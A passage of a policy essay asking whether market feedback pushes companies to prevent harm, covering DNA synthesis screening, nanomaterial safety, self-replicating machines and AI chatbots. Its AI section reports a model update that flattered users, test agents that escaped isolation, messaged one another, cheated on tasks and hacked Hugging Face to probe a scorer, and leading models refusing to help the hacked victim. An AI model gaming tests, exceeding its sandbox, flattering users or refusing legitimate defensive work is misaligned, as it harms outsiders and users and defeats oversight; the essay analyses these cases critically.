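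So market feedback can produce some safety even when the likely victims are strangers. Mehta and Hopkins mention reputation as one of the companies' motives, along with real concern about misuse. But according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the industry also acted partly to make sure that any official requirements would be well-reasoned. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* adds that American law already restricts who may receive certain sequences, including those for some toxins, and that companies must screen for at least these to avoid breaking it. It is hard to say how much screening there would have been if companies had only their customers to worry about.

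Voluntary screening also left gaps. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 major companies commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently, but they give no figure for the share of the market covered. BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers, belong to the IGSC and say that they screen, although China has no national policy on screening. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that many suppliers elsewhere, especially in poorer countries, have no explicit mandate to screen. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. This target may be within reach, because a small number of companies and countries dominate the supply of the more complex genes.

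It is also difficult to find out how well the companies that claim to screen actually do it. The Guardian tested one supplier once, so its result can't be generalized to the rest of the industry or to screening today. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards* reports that there is no agreed way to verify a company's screening, and that practice remains very uneven. Companies have commercial reasons to keep outsiders away, since a customer's sequences may be valuable trade secrets and many contracts bar the company from sharing them. A customer who wanted to buy only from careful suppliers would therefore have to rely on the suppliers' own claims. Careless companies can make the same claims, which reduces the benefit a careful company gets from a good reputation.

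### Why careful companies want their rivals bound

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack asks the US Congress to regulate his own industry. His company sells synthetic DNA and screens its orders. He says screening costs money, delays some deliveries and sometimes means turning business away, and that a supplier that doesn't screen may win the order instead. Two larger companies, Twist and Ginkgo, have also endorsed bills that would require screening.

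A rule that requires every supplier to screen orders may cost a careful company less than its own voluntary policy does, even if the checks are identical. Screening costs about £1 per order, but this is a small part of what a careful company stands to lose. Most of the potential loss comes from customers going elsewhere. If every supplier has to screen, customers can no longer avoid the delay by switching, and companies can add the cost to their prices without losing sales to competitors that don't have it.

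Companies also share a reputation. If one supplier's DNA caused an outbreak, frightened governments would probably restrict all suppliers, including any that had screened faithfully for twenty years. Gammack complains that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work, and his own company can't protect itself from that by being careful.

Large companies also have a less admirable motive for supporting a strict rule. They can absorb the cost of paperwork more easily than small ones, so the rule might protect them from new competitors. Mehta and Hopkins take this risk seriously, but they think public technical standards and independent firms that sell screening as a service would let small suppliers comply without building expensive systems of their own. Franz and colleagues add that free screening software has already cut the cost considerably. The risk doesn't seem great enough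 to justify leaving screening voluntary, but it is a good reason not to let the biggest companies write the details of the rule.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that a national rule may also lead buyers to turn to cheaper foreign suppliers that don't have to screen. Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic about the United States, because its buyers make some 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and few suppliers would want to lose them. If American rules covered everything sold to Americans, foreign companies would have to meet them too. Mehta and Hopkins think such rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

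### What the law requires

The United States has so far made screening a condition of research funding instead of requiring it of every supplier. In April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which would require scientists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened. The first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. By then President Trump had withdrawn the Biden order behind the OSTP framework, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025 he signed a new order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline by fifteen months.

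The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the new policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and screening systems itself, so companies will no longer just vouch for themselves.

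The penalties fall on the buyers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a university that couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic can still lose its grants before anyone falls ill.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so in December 2026 it is just starting to apply. It also leaves a good deal out:

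- **Private buyers.** By one estimate in *A risk-based framework*, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of DNA orders that escape the policy could be larger, because drug companies and contract laboratories are among the main buyers. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, as the biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes in 王's report. NTI sees little reason for a supplier with only private customers to do so.
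- **Old machines.** New benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall tells 王 that many older machines are already in laboratories, and the policy merely encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them.
- **Money and permanence.** NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no guaranteed budget for it. A later president could also change the policy without asking Congress.

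Congress could close the first gap. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, a January 2026 Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers. The House has its own bill. In mid-November, NTI was urging Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term.

Britain has only voluntary guidance, published in October 2024. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering legislation, possibly an amendment to an existing law.

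The European Union may go further than either. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever its customers are. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. A fine of that size would give a company a much better reason to screen than the remote prospect of being sued after a pandemic, because a company that failed to screen could pay the fine and would probably have to. But the act is still a proposal, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

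At the end of 2026, the United States, the EU and Britain all lack a general law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders and customers. The American policy is a real improvement on an honour system. Gronvall supports screening but regards it as one tool among many. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural epidemics.

### Models that design DNA

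People increasingly use AI to design biological sequences before they order any DNA. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, learned from roughly 128,000 genomes much as a chatbot learns from text. Its makers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. Nielsen reports that the precaution had its intended effect. The model rates real human viruses as biologically implausible and performs very badly when asked to generate one.

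However, the Arc Institute released the model and its training code openly, so other people can train it further on their own data. The makers warned that further training for a particular task might undo the precaution. Nielsen thinks someone could almost certainly undo it quickly and easily, mainly because people have often removed similar safeguards from language models.

Gene therapy gives companies a legitimate reason to restore the data on human viruses that was left out of a biological design model as a safeguard. Developers of virus-delivered treatments such as Zolgensma want viruses that enter human cells well and don't provoke the immune system. A model trained without data on human viruses is of little use to them. Microsoft could please its customers by making Tay safer, because they wanted its insults gone, but customers for a biological design model may want the excluded data.

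Not every drug company with a retrained model is a danger to the public. Biologists disagree about how soon AI will be able to design a working virus from scratch, if it ever can. A company could also keep its model to itself, and would often want to, because the model would be valuable. But that reason is commercial, and a company that expected to earn more by selling or publishing its model would have little financial reason to keep it secret, even if releasing it were unsafe.

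A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes the DNA, which is why Mehta and Hopkins still regard synthesis as the best place to stop misuse. But most screening systems check for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack expects this method to become less reliable as AI produces designs unlike anything in nature. NIST is developing tests that measure what a screening system can detect, rather than check whether it has the right list. Better detection methods will also need funding, but they are a public good, so no single DNA company has much reason to pay for the research by itself.

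## Applying the test to nanomaterials and self-replicating machines

The five questions give such different answers for engineered nanomaterials and for molecular manufacturing that the two need separate treatment.

### Nanomaterials on sale

A substance can behave differently as very small particles, partly because chemical reactions tend to happen at surfaces. For spheres of the same material, surface area per gram is inversely proportional to diameter, so particles 10 nanometres across have a hundred times as much surface per gram as particles 1,000 nanometres across. This extra surface can make a material more useful, but it can also make a fairly harmless powder more reactive inside the body.

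The number of consumer products whose makers said they used nanotechnology rose from about 50 in 2005 to over 1,000 in August 2009 and 1,300 by the end of 2010, according to Rejeski in *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*. These rough figures come from an inventory at the Wilson Center, the Washington research institute where Rejeski worked. The inventory relied on manufacturers' own claims, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). It could therefore include products with no nanomaterial in them, and it probably missed products whose makers didn't advertise their use of nanotechnology.

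Carbon nanotubes caused the most concern. Manufacturers use these strong, light, rolled-up sheets of carbon in electronics and composite materials. The tubes can also be long, thin and durable, the properties that make asbestos fibres dangerous. Rejeski traces the first warning to a 1992 letter in *Nature* from Gerald Coles, an industrial hygienist. In 1998 *Science* published an article on whether nanotubes were the next asbestos. Several scientists in the field played the idea down, including the Nobel Prize winner Richard Smalley, who reportedly didn't want talk of hypothetical dangers to undermine support for nanotechnology.

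Ten years later a group led from Edinburgh tested the comparison on mice, injecting 50 micrograms of material into each animal's abdomen (Poland, Duffin and Kinloch, 2008, *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity*). Some mice received long nanotubes and others short or tangled ones. For comparison, other mice received long or short asbestos fibres, or carbon black, a powder that contains no fibres. The researchers chose the abdomen because its lining resembles the lining around the lungs, where mesothelioma usually begins.

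The researchers measured inflammation after a day and looked a week later for granulomas, which are small clumps of immune cells. Long nanotubes caused both, as long asbestos fibres did, while the short and tangled nanotubes caused little reaction. This is probably because immune cells can swallow a short fibre and carry it away, but when they try to swallow a long one, they can't close around it and they release damaging chemicals.

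The experiment lasted a week, so it could not show whether nanotubes cause cancer. The researchers injected the fibres, so it also did not test whether people who inhale them would get enough of them into the lining of the chest. The UK Government (2009) concluded that the study proved nanotubes and asbestos share one step on the path to mesothelioma, but not that nanotubes would cause the disease. Schmidt (2009), in *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*, reported that nobody had yet linked any case of human poisoning to a commercial nanomaterial. The animal evidence against some nanotubes later grew stronger. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one type, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and found too little evidence to classify the others.

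The industry's best reply was that people would be less exposed to nanotubes than they had been to asbestos. Sean Murdoch, the head of a nanotechnology trade group, told Schmidt that unprotected workers had mined asbestos by the million tons, whereas laboratories handled nanotubes under strict safety rules and finished products held them firmly in place. Sally Tinkle, a US government health scientist, answered that products can release the particles as they wear out and decompose after people throw them away. Murdoch is probably right that nanotubes will never cause harm on the scale of asbestos. But his argument depends on companies continuing to handle nanotubes carefully, and the question here is what would make companies do so.

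Market feedback gives nanotube manufacturers only weak reasons to prevent harm. The people most at risk are workers who handle loose fibres, rather than customers who buy a finished tennis racquet. Any cancers would probably take decades to appear. Tracing them might be even harder than it was for asbestos, because nanotubes vary so much. Rejeski cites a calculation that differences in manufacture, length, purification and coating allow more than 50,000 versions of single-walled nanotubes alone. Many of the companies were also small and might no longer exist by the time anyone sued. The main difference from the worst biological disasters is that society would survive the harm, so regulators could still limit it if they learned about it early enough.

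### Asking companies to volunteer what they knew

Britain's environment department, Defra (2006), said there was so little evidence about the risks of nanomaterials that it was hard to judge whether existing rules covered them. It decided to ask companies to submit their data voluntarily.

The British scheme ran for two years from September 2006. It had received six submissions by April 2007 and nine by that autumn, and Technology Law Source (2008) reported that the total was still nine in May 2008. *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009), by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, gives a final total of 11, but the UK Government later counted 13. At least two of the submissions came from universities.

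The American programme started in January 2008 and did somewhat better. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. By December, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials. A market research firm estimated that up to 1,000 companies might be making or using nanomaterials.

Most of the submissions described the material and how the company used it, and very few included toxicity studies. The EPA had also invited companies to help produce new test data, and only four agreed. The agency concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their nanomaterials voluntarily, though it still called the programme a success at its halfway point.

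The EPA estimated that companies had left about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale out of their submissions. This figure is uncertain because the EPA had to compile its list of commercial materials from two databases designed for other purposes. Grouping the materials by chemical gives a less extreme result. Of 91 chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form, 28 appeared in the submissions, but only 15 of those as commercial products.

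People disagreed about why so few companies took part. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that British companies were unsure what the scheme covered and raised resources and confidentiality as problems. *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that Defra's scientific advisers blamed the guidance. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, blamed the lack of any threat. A group that included companies and campaigners had urged the EPA to prepare compulsory rules as a backstop and limit its basic scheme to six months, but the EPA had done neither.

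The American results suggest that better administration can solve only part of the problem. The EPA had learned from other countries that a voluntary scheme needs confidentiality, deadlines and active promotion. It got more replies than Britain did, but found hardly any more willingness to test.

A company can have a financial reason not to test its materials, because testing is expensive and may bring it no benefit. Rejeski cites an estimate that assessing 190 nanomaterials already in production would cost between $249m and almost $1.2bn, or roughly $1.3m to $6.3m each. Reassuring results would also benefit every competitor that sells the same material, while injured workers could use alarming results as evidence against the company, as they did with asbestos manufacturers' own records.

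To address this, Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution proposed a legal duty to report any reasonable suspicion that a material was dangerous. Companies that complied would get some immunity from criminal prosecution if problems emerged later. The UK Government rejected the new duty and said that obeying existing safety law conferred no immunity, although it might provide a defence. Immunity from prosecution would still have left companies open to lawsuits for damages, so it would have removed only part of their reason to stay ignorant.

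Public fear didn't help much either. An analyst at an investment firm told Schmidt that companies that used no nanomaterials had started saying so in their reports to shareholders. Murdoch complained that fear discouraged companies from branding their products as nanotechnology. A company worried about its reputation could test its material, but it could also remove the word "nano" from the packet, and then customers couldn't tell which products to avoid.

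Kuzma and Kuzhabekova, in *Nanotechnology, voluntary oversight, and corporate social performance*, found that older and larger companies gave the EPA more of the information it asked for, including safety data, and claimed less of it as confidential. One would expect this if companies take more care when they have more to lose. But large companies also have more staff to fill in forms, and the study can't easily separate the two explanations.

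### The DuPont framework

The most impressive voluntary effort came from one of those large companies, the American chemical manufacturer DuPont. In June 2007 it published the *Nano Risk Framework* with Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund). Under the framework, a company describes a material and its uses, then works out its hazards and who might be exposed to it at every stage from manufacture to disposal. The company uses this to assess the risks, choose precautions and decide whether to go ahead. It must record its reasons and review them as new information arrives.

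Under the framework, a company that doesn't know how dangerous a material is should make reasonable worst-case assumptions, which can force it to adopt expensive precautions. A test that shows the material to be fairly safe can then pay for itself by making some of those precautions unnecessary.

DuPont tried the framework on three materials, including iron particles that could clean polluted groundwater. It decided not to use the iron at its own sites until it knew more about what the particles turned into underground. Market feedback may well have contributed to this caution, since DuPont had large assets and sold many other products that a scandal could damage. But a company with little to lose could ignore the framework. A coalition of trade unions and environmental groups had rejected the project for this reason in April 2007 and called for binding rules.

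### What compulsory rules added

American law already required companies to notify the EPA before manufacturing a new chemical, and the EPA had received more than fifty such notices for nanomaterials since January 2005. It could then require gloves and respirators, restrict how the company used the material or order tests. But it treated a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as the same chemical, so a company could make nanoscale silver, for example, without notifying the EPA. Some manufacturers also assumed that nanotubes counted as ordinary carbon, until the EPA declared in October 2008 that they did not. Rejeski puts the delay between the first warning about nanotubes and regulatory action at more than 15 years.

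*National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials* explains that since 2012 France has required anyone who produces, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of nanomaterials a year to report them. The French environment ministry's first report on the register, in 2013, counted declarations from several hundred companies. That figure is not quite comparable with Britain's 13 replies, because the French rule includes distributors and covers common industrial powders such as silica, but the difference is far too large for the definitions to explain fully.

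A register mainly shows the government what is in use. A review on the website of BMUV, the German environment ministry, describes an attempt to use the French data to estimate how much of 188 nanomaterials would reach Europe's air, soil and water. The estimates were so uncertain that the researchers reduced them to "high", "medium", "low" and "zero", and they didn't consider toxicity. Regulators could use these categories to decide which nanomaterials to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

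The European Union places more of that work on companies. Under REACH, its main chemicals law, a manufacturer or importer must register a substance and supply safety data. *Risk Perceptions and Safety Cultures in the Handling of Nanomaterials* notes that since January 2020 companies have had to register nanoscale forms specifically, and can no longer rely only on data about larger particles. Companies generally have to register a substance only if they make or import at least one tonne a year, ten thousand times the French threshold. A company that makes 900 kilograms of nanotubes a year in France must declare them to the French government but need not register them under REACH.

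The EU also requires cosmetics companies to identify nanoscale ingredients on the label, which gives customers some of the information they need to choose. But it has banned several of these ingredients, including colloidal silver and gold, instead of leaving the choice to customers. The ban followed concerns from the EU's scientific advisers and took full effect in 2025.

The United States moved more slowly. The EPA proposed a one-time reporting rule for nanomaterials in 2015 and adopted it in 2017, seven years after its voluntary programme was due to end.

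### Machines that could copy themselves

Molecular manufacturing raises a different problem. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler called the machines that would do the building "assemblers" and imagined them about the size of bacteria. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) compares their work to plugging Lego blocks together. Because an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, Drexler calculated that it could move back and forth about fifty million times as quickly.

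Building anything large would take an enormous number of assemblers, and Drexler's solution was to have them build one another. He imagined a machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, the number of machines after t seconds would be:

N = 2^(t ÷ 1,000)

After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. Drexler calculated that in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of ingredients first. Machines in a bottle of special chemicals would soon run out, but he feared that somebody might build machines that could live on ordinary plants and soil, as bacteria do, and that these would spread too fast for anyone to stop. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

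Physical limits would probably slow such machines down. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated that replicators spreading slowly enough to avoid an obvious rise in temperature might need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster replicators would give off more heat and so be easier to detect.

Free-living replicators do about as badly on the five questions as any technology could. Everyone would be a victim, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue or learn from the mistake. Exponential growth also leaves little time to react. If the machines had used up 1% of the available material when somebody noticed them, they would need fewer than seven more doublings to consume the rest, which would take less than two hours at Drexler's speed. Freitas's slower replicators might give governments time to respond, but lost sales and insurance premiums would still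 be useless, since customers and insurers would be caught in the same disaster.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, concluded that people should not pursue such research at all. In his April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he argued that the world should give up technologies that were too dangerous and limit the search for some kinds of knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large government programmes, but Joy feared that small groups, or even individuals, could misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He also feared that companies competing for profit were rushing to develop all three.

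Drexler had already considered and rejected giving up the research, because those who refused to stop would then develop the technology first. Others suggested keeping nanotechnology under military control. But the most important reply to Joy was that a company could get nearly all the benefits of molecular manufacturing without building the self-replicating machines he feared.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler made this argument in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). They described a factory in which tiny machines stay fixed in place, receive purified chemicals from outside and follow instructions from a computer. Such a factory could still build a copy of itself. If each copy took a day to build, an owner who started with one factory would have 1,024 after ten days, but none could run without a supply of power and chemicals. A free-living replicator would have to find its own fuel and raw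 materials in the wild and carry its own instructions, which would make it much harder to design and worse at manufacturing.

Joy expected competition to push companies towards dangerous machines, whereas Phoenix and Drexler thought a company would have "little incentive" to build one. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted governments to ban anything resembling a free-living replicator, but they considered new weapons a more serious danger than replicators.

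### Whether a lack of buyers is a safeguard

Phoenix and Drexler are probably right about ordinary customers. Someone who wants a cheap computer or a strong bicycle frame has no use for a machine that can survive in a forest. A self-copying product would also be hard to make money from, because each buyer could supply the next one. Seed companies have a mild version of this problem, since farmers can replant part of the harvest, and they deal with it by using contracts and selling hybrids that don't breed true.

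But this protection applies only to things that people build to sell. Programmers wrote self-copying computer viruses for years, often as pranks, although nobody was buying them. Scientists are also developing gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations, despite a lack of commercial demand. They want to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and there may be good reasons to release a gene drive. Charities pay for much of this work because its benefits would go to people who can't pay for it themselves.

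Commercial demand for self-replicating machines could also appear. If a company had to remove pollution from an entire ocean, releasing a few machines that copied themselves would be much cheaper than manufacturing enough to cover it. The customer would then be paying partly for the machines' ability to survive in the wild. And if tabletop factories became common, their owners might be able to build a replicator without persuading any company to make it, unless the factories were built to block dangerous designs.

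So far, technical difficulty has probably protected people more than lack of demand. Smalley argued publicly that assemblers could never work as Drexler described, because a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already build complicated molecules without fingers. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing systems might eventually perform.

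Scientists have built some of the simpler parts. IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms in 1989. In 2011 a team at New York University made small DNA structures that could produce copies of themselves, but only when the researchers supplied ready-made pieces and controlled each step. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order over many hours, whereas a living cell can join several every second. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a tabletop molecular factory, let alone an artificial machine that can feed and copy itself in the wild.

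The market has also steered effort away from these goals, because nanomaterials and laboratory tools bring in money much sooner. Zyvex, a Texas company founded in 1997 to build an assembler, went on to sell nanotube materials and instruments for handling tiny objects. It is hard to tell how much faster the research would have gone if the result had had eager buyers.

A ban on free-living replicators would cause unusually little economic harm today, because no company earns anything from them and no workers or customers depend on them. If a profitable use appeared before the ban, the ban would face the kind of resistance Collingridge described.

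## Applying the test to AI: which faults customers punish

Unlike self-copying machines, which nobody is waiting to buy, AI already has an enormous number of users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and that they make up 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users in all. AI companies therefore hear from their customers far more than a DNA supplier or a nanotube manufacturer does. But customers react only to faults they notice and dislike, so it helps to sort the faults by who notices them and whom they harm.

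| Fault | Who notices | Who pays | How customers react |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model insults people | Everyone, at once | Users and the company | They complain or leave |
| The model flatters its users | Few users, unless it is extreme | Users, slowly | They often reward it |
| The model attacks an outside company during a test | The victim | Mostly the victim | They may have no reason to react |
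| The model helps a malicious user | The victims, perhaps much later | The public | The malicious user is satisfied |
| The model misbehaves only when nobody can tell | Perhaps nobody | Anyone | They don't know about it |

### Tay and the models that followed

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day. The company had tested Tay and had some reason for confidence, because a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users in China. But some Twitter users worked out how to make Tay produce abuse, which Microsoft's testers had not foreseen. The abuse was public, and readers knew Tay was Microsoft's product. Microsoft apologised two days after the launch. Zo, the chatbot it released later that year, avoided politics and religion.

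A chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject isn't very useful, so companies needed a better way to make models polite. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. That text contains both insults and good advice, so the model can produce either.

Training from human feedback changes which of these the model tends to produce. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. After many such choices, a second program learns to give each answer a score that predicts what people will prefer. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the usual formula is:

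Chance that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the program predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. The company then trains the language model by trial and error to write answers with high scores. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, replaces many of the human choices with an AI model's judgements based on a written list of principles.

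This training makes a model better behaved and much easier to sell. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had not been trained this way.

Nielsen's claim that Tay's failure encouraged these methods is plausible, but the failure probably had more to do with companies adopting them than with their invention. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Some of these researchers were worried about controlling much more powerful future AI, rather than about rude chatbots.

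Customers also differ in how they want a chatbot to behave. Nielsen mentions Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a partial exception to the pattern. Its makers use similar safety methods but tune them differently, perhaps because Musk wants to attract users who consider themselves edgier. Market feedback makes a chatbot behave the way its buyers want, which may not be what everyone else wants.

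### A fault that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also reinforced people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI published an explanation of the flattery on 2 May. It had started to include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers in the scores it used for training. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. According to OpenAI, the changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting the flattery.

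An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the company's main measure and 1 with users, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 3. If the users' score has weight w and the main measure has weight 1 − w, the honest answer totals 2 − w and the flattering one totals 1 + 2w. The honest answer wins as long as w is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company has asked for it and the honest answer still scores higher on the main measure.

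OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The results of the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It trusted the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI reversed the update within days of public ridicule, which could count as a success for market feedback, but users' approval had also helped to cause the problem. Each flattering answer is pleasant to read, and any damage to the user's judgement builds up slowly. People noticed this update because its flattery was so exaggerated that they could laugh about it together. A model only slightly more flattering than the previous one might have stayed in use and earned OpenAI more money.

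Later events suggest that many customers do want something like this. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less flattering. So many users missed GPT-4o's warmth that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

Advertising could make the incentive stronger. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that on one day in late 2026 OpenAI was selling adverts at a rate of $3bn a year. A company that sells adverts can earn more when people keep talking to its chatbot, whether or not the conversation is good for them.

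### The break-in at Hugging Face

Users at least have a chance to notice when a chatbot flatters them. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face, a company that was not using them. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

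METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat in the test. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face's investigators thought that they were after the solutions. METR found from the agents' written reasoning that some had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

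METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that often made mistakes, and some of the agents' messages were missing. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but OpenAI doesn't dispute that its models carried out the attack.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they were supposed to submit, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. They broke into another company, but this did not improve their scores.

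The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and OpenAI partly blames the attack on this persistence. Customers usually want persistence, because someone who uses an agent to fix a program doesn't want it to stop at the first difficulty and will probably be pleased if it finds an unexpected workaround. A company can easily train persistence too strongly, because the buyer benefits from it while somebody else may suffer.

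Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible or which model the attacker had used (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

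OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it stopped working. Engineers repaired the service and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. An alarm on 19 July, when the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own computers, finally led the company to discover what was happening.

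OpenAI thus acted quickly when its own systems were in trouble. This doesn't prove it cared less about other companies, because any company can watch its own computers more easily than another company's. Either way, outsiders may have to discover the harm themselves.

### Who paid for it

The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside specialists, and its staff worked round the clock. OpenAI reports that the attack did not affect its own customers' data or interrupt its products.

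When Hugging Face asked the leading AI models to analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model that anyone can download and run. Companies have good reasons to make their models refuse requests about hacking, including avoiding embarrassment. But here the refusals hindered the victim, while the agents that carried out the attack ran with fewer safeguards.

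Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, did not sue OpenAI. Instead, he asked it to publish full records of the agents' activity and provide $100m worth of computing power for research on defences (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either by the end of July. The hack did lead OpenAI to pay for a long investigation, tighten its security and delay some training.

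Other people did go to court. On 29 September, a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. The group says it diverted work and resources to deal with the incident. It accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions and wants the court to forbid any repetition (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A recent California law prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

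California's attorney general filed a second lawsuit on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The complaint lists Wikimedia (the foundation behind Wikipedia) and Australian government websites among the outsiders involved. Not every incident was a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman told reporters the state was singling out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

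If the state's numbers are right, the public had not heard about roughly two thirds of the incidents, so customers who wanted to punish OpenAI for harming outsiders could not have reacted to those.

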